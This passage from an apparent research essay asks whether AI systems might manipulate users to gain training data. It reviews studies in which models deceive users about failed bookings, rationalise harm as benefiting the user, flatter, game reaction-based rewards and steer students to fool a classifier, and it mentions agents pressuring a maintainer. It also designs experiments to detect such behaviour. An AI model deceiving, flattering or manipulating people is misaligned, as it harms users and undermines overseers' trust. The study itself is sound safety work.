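Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into the training, did little to stop harmful replies in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. The second, having another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training, often helped. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking if they were sure about New York in that weather.

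When a model could reason in a private scratchpad before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful replies as being good for the user, even when this meant misreading what the user had written. It was often openly willing to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit, and only rarely gave a harmful motive without that excuse.

This result is a warning about premise 5, because a modest amount of reward for approval overcame existing safety training that should have outweighed any reason to manipulate. The experiment has no bearing on premise 1, because the model had nothing to gain from data. It also involved no real users. When Williams and colleagues lengthened the conversations to up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models were not noticeably more harmful than before. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a model trained this way would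 plan a quarrel to unfold over weeks.

### Training on live reactions

A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Such a model could easily have told the woman in the birthday dinner case that her brother had left her out on purpose, and so started the quarrel without having any use for her reply as training data.

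The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The usual safeguards did not stop the release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. This is the company's own account, without figures for how often the model behaved badly or what users did as a result. It is still useful evidence on premise 5, because it shows that a developer can weaken a restraint by accident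 and that the people affected may approve.

Other developers have described smaller problems of the same kind. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained to attract "Love Reactions" began to say goodbye more often, because warm farewells had attracted them before. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent with a moderate weight on this reward and to 2.8 per cent with a heavy one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them and wishing them a good night. Its developers decided that such signals were too easy to exploit to be used directly as a reward, so they used them only to help rank candidate replies.

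*CharacterFlywheel* also reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions. Cursor's coding assistant had the opposite problem and asked needless questions. So a reward based on users' reactions can make a model ask too little or too much, and neither pattern shows whether the model has an interest in the answers.

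*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the assistant on such reactions. In a live comparison summarised on daily.dev, the model's edits survived 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. This supports the claim in premise 3 that people supply data worth having. But Cursor needed nothing more intrusive than watching people work to get these data.

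*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also relies on observing users. Its method builds a description of each user from long-term interactions, noting for example that someone likes statistics, and rewards replies that suit the description. A system like this can learn a good deal about people without having a reason to get them to reveal more about themselves.

### Rewards for learning about people

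Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the argument so far in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. They trained a language model to teach school subjects to simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. The model was not told which a student preferred. It received one reward for teaching well and another, a curiosity reward, for finding out the student's preference.

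A separate model, the classifier, read the conversation after each exchange and estimated the probability of each type of student. Wan and colleagues tried several ways of turning these estimates into a reward. The main one was

r = p(true type, after the exchange) − p(true type, before it).

If the classifier starts at 50 per cent and reaches 95 per cent, the teacher's reward is 0.45, and further conversation adds nothing unless the estimate improves. In another version, the teacher received a reward of p(true type) − 0.5 at every turn, so ten more turns after the classifier had reached 95 per cent would add 4.5. Teachers with this per-turn reward learned to drag their conversations out.

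That result bears on whether a system seeks data as an end or as a means. Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that a bonus for improvement, suitably discounted over time, makes the best strategy easier to find without changing it. In theory, a teacher with such a bonus would learn about its students only as far as this helped it teach. Their own version leaves out the discount, so over a whole conversation it adds up to the total improvement in the estimate. A teacher could therefore still gain a little by learning about a student in ways that didn't help the lesson.

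With most of the rewards, the teacher got its information by asking. In the sample conversations, it either opens by asking how the student likes to learn, or offers a hands-on activity first and asks when the student hesitates. With the main reward, it learned to ask in its first message. Premise 4 would predict this when asking is easy. The simulated students knew their preferences and had no reason to hide them, so they answered plain questions fully.

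One reward, which had a different effect, was given to the teacher when the classifier was certain, whether or not it was right. Suppose the classifier becomes 95 per cent sure that a student prefers hands-on activities. The certainty reward is about 0.71 bits whether or not this is true, but the per-turn accuracy reward is 0.45 if it is true and −0.45 if the student actually prefers stories.

Wan and colleagues had a language model compare conversations from each trained teacher with those from a baseline teacher that had no curiosity reward. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained teacher won.

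| What the curiosity reward paid for | Adapting to students who prefer stories | Adapting to students who prefer activities | General quality of the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in accuracy | 94 | 56.5 | 40.25 |
| Improvement in log accuracy | 94.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| Accuracy at every turn | 66.5 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Information gain | 66.5 | 81.5 | 33 |
| Certainty | 0.5 | 96 | 64.75 |

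The teacher that was rewarded for certainty treated every student as a hands-on learner. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the teacher was trying to convince the classifier that all students were the same type. In their example, a student says they love stories and games. The teacher answers that it prefers hands-on learning "too", as if the student had just said so, and proposes an experiment. In their next message, the student says they learn best by doing things, and they later call the class the best ever.

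Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a system that steered a person because it was rewarded for learning about them, so it bears directly on premise 2. The teacher gained only the appearance of knowledge, however. Orseau's ideal agent could not earn reward this way, but the teacher's reward came from a separate classifier, which Wan and colleagues kept fixed throughout training and which could be wrong.

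The reward for information gain has the same weakness when a classifier measures the gain. If the classifier moves from even odds to 95 per cent confidence that a student is one type, the gain is 0.71 bits whether or not the student is that type. The teacher with this reward adapted better than the baseline to students who preferred stories, but for these students it lost 84.5 per cent of comparisons with the teacher rewarded for accuracy at every turn. A developer who approximates information gain in a real system may therefore get some of this steering as a side effect. Wan and colleagues also blame the main teaching reward, which took no account of students' preferences, and noticed similar behaviour in the baseline.

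The last column of the table suggests that manipulation can be hard to detect. The controlling teacher won more comparisons on general quality than any other teacher, because the judge assessed clarity and enthusiasm and had no information about the student's preferences. The same gap in evaluation allowed the GPT-4o update to be released, since the users who tried it were pleased with it.

The experiment leaves much of the argument untested. The students were simulated and came in only two types. The teacher learned about each student in order to teach that student, and its reward did not depend on producing better training data for a later model. Wan and colleagues also designed a task in which a model recommends exercise to people with 20 attributes each, but their reported results for it come from a scripted agent that asks a fixed series of plain questions. The agent succeeded 88 per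 cent of the time.

### Later rewards, and people who won't tell

More recent systems tie the reward for learning more closely to a purpose. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards an agent for a user's reply according to how much the agent's next decision differs from the one it would have made had the reply been hidden. It combines this reward with one for completing the task, which should keep the agent from collecting facts for their own sake. However, an upsetting remark that drew out a useful reply would earn the same credit as a question that drew out the same reply.

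*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) adds the possibility that people will leave. Its dialogue agent explores the traits of a simulated user whose style comes from real conversations. At each turn, the simulated user estimates how likely it is to end the chat, and that estimate becomes part of the agent's reward. This training gives the agent a reason not to offend people, which bears on premise 4 because losing users is one of the main risks of manipulating them. It also gives the agent a reason to keep people talking for longer than they would otherwise choose.

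Neither approach deals with people who would prefer not to say what they know, which is where manipulation would be most useful. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, study this situation using 1,000 simulated interviews built from Chinese criminal cases. One language model plays a lawyer and another plays a defendant instructed to avoid revealing unfavourable facts. At each turn, their system chooses a style of questioning for the lawyer, ranging from open invitations to describe the day to a confrontational style that points out gaps in the defendant's story.

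The system's reward is the share of the remaining gap in its knowledge that it closes:

r = (gap before − gap after) / gap before.

Wang and colleagues scale the reward to keep training stable, so halving the gap earns 0.5 whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.1 to 0.05. As a result, the incentive to find things out doesn't weaken as the interview goes on, even though the last facts to emerge are probably the ones the defendant most wants to keep private.

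By the end of the interviews, the system had recovered more information than any fixed style of questioning did. On a second, more detailed set of cases, the open-ended style was the runner-up. These results give some support to the idea behind premise 4 that plain asking misses information. But confrontational questions are open pressure rather than manipulation, since the defendant can see what the lawyer is after. The simulation also assumes that people will disclose an unfavourable fact once a question is specific and appropriate enough, whereas real defendants might stop talking. Wang and colleagues intend the method to help professionals such as lawyers, and say that anyone who deploys it should be open with users and get their informed consent.

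All these systems use the information in the same conversation. An older robotics paper, *Autonomous Curiosity for Real-Time Training Onboard Robotic Agents* (2021), comes closer to premise 1, because its agent seeks data to train a model. The agent decides when to ask a user for the correct answer in a detection task that a second model, the trainee, is learning. Its reward is learning progress, measured by the fall in the trainee's error. The designers expected that an agent with only this reward would ask the user at every step, since that would produce the cleanest data, so they added a penalty for each request.

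So designers who thought about a system of this kind predicted that it would pester people, not deceive them. But their agent could only ask people questions. If a system with more options is penalized for each question but not for remarks that get people talking, the penalty could make those remarks relatively more attractive. To avoid this, designers would have to penalize the burden on the user however the system imposed it.

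Whether asking works with real people can partly be tested. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the assistants' questions in four public collections of conversations by type. They classed between 17 and 28 per cent as "curiosity-oriented", such as asking why something happened or what the user was assuming. The rest mostly dealt with the task or offered to continue. They then paired each curious question with another kind of question from the same family of models on the same broad topic, and compared what users wrote next.

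| Collection | Extra words in the user's reply after a curious question |
| --- | --- |
| WildChat | 11.3 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.9 |
| ShareGPT | 3.3 |
| OASST1 (people wrote the assistant's side) | −0.2 |

In the first three collections, users' replies also contained more signs of reasoning, such as asking why or how. Borah and colleagues stress that these are associations. Conversations in which people have more to say may also be the ones that invite curious questions. If curious questions do lead to richer replies, that counts against premise 4, because a developer could get richer data from real users by having the assistant ask better questions. Improving on current practice in this way may add more than going from good questions to manipulation would.

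### What a direct test would need

Two findings from August 2026 involve more capable agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how a scorer worked. The UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. Neither case concerned training data.

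None of the studies above describes a system that manipulated people to obtain training data. The researchers weren't looking for one, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

An experiment to detect manipulation aimed at generating training data would need a system that stands to gain from that data. Researchers could retrain a model on the system's conversations and either reward the system according to how much the model improved, or give the system a goal that depends on the later model and tell it about the retraining. The system would also need a real choice of methods. Some users should answer questions freely, some should refuse, and some should be unable to say what they would do in a situation until it happens. Researchers should also be able to vary how much the system must give up to ask users or to pay them, since premise 4 is a claim about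 which method works best.

Simulated users would need to know something the assistant doesn't. If the same language model plays both the assistant and the users, the users' reactions may contain little that the assistant couldn't have written itself. One solution is to give each simulated family hidden rules, such as how long its members stay angry after a slight, and keep them out of everything the assistant has read. The researchers would then know exactly how many bits of information a quarrel could reveal.

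The motive is harder to establish, because an assistant that starts quarrels might be seeking data, approval or predictability. Researchers can tell these motives apart by changing one feature of the setup at a time and seeing whether the assistant starts fewer quarrels.

| Change to the experiment | If it provokes people for training data | If it does so for approval | If it does so to make them predictable |
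| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer stops training on the conversations | Fewer quarrels | No change | No change |
| The later model already understands quarrels | Fewer quarrels | No change | No change |
| Users stop rating replies | No change | Fewer quarrels | No change |
| The system's score no longer depends on predicting its own users | No change | No change | Fewer quarrels |

Researchers should make each change in two ways. The first is to tell a trained system that nobody will train on its conversations. A system that provokes people only out of habit would carry on regardless, so this tests whether it does so to generate training data. The second is to train separate systems with and without the retraining step, which tests whether the incentive produces the habit. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest the answer could depend on the training procedure, so it would be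 worth trying more than one.

Researchers must also decide which messages count as manipulation. Borah and colleagues have a category for leading questions, but their human and automated judges disagreed mainly about questions that were sensitive, leading or confusing. The judges' agreement on whether a question was curious was 92 per cent, but this is not reassuring if the disagreements fall on the cases that matter. The scratchpads in Williams and colleagues' experiment are a reason not to rely on a system's stated motives. A safer measure is what the user would have believed and done without the message, which researchers can find out in a simulation by rerunning the conversation with the message removed.

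The number of conversations researchers need depends on whether the system targets particular users. Suppose an assistant makes hurtful remarks in 1 per cent of conversations when nobody trains on them. When somebody does train on them, it also makes such remarks to half of the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible. The overall rate rises only to about 2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, researchers would need about 2,400 conversations under each condition. If they could look only at the susceptible users, a few dozen would be plenty. They could do this in a simulation, because they would have written the users' descriptions.

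A simulation can show that a system would manipulate people who behave as the researchers imagined. Testing it on real people would mean letting it try to manipulate them, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment that might provoke family quarrels. Volunteers could instead play a cooperative game with an assistant that learns from their disagreements, after agreeing that it might try to influence them in ways the researchers would explain later. Arguments over a game are a poor substitute for family quarrels, but the players' reactions would not be scripted, and the players could notice what the assistant was doing and stop talking to it.
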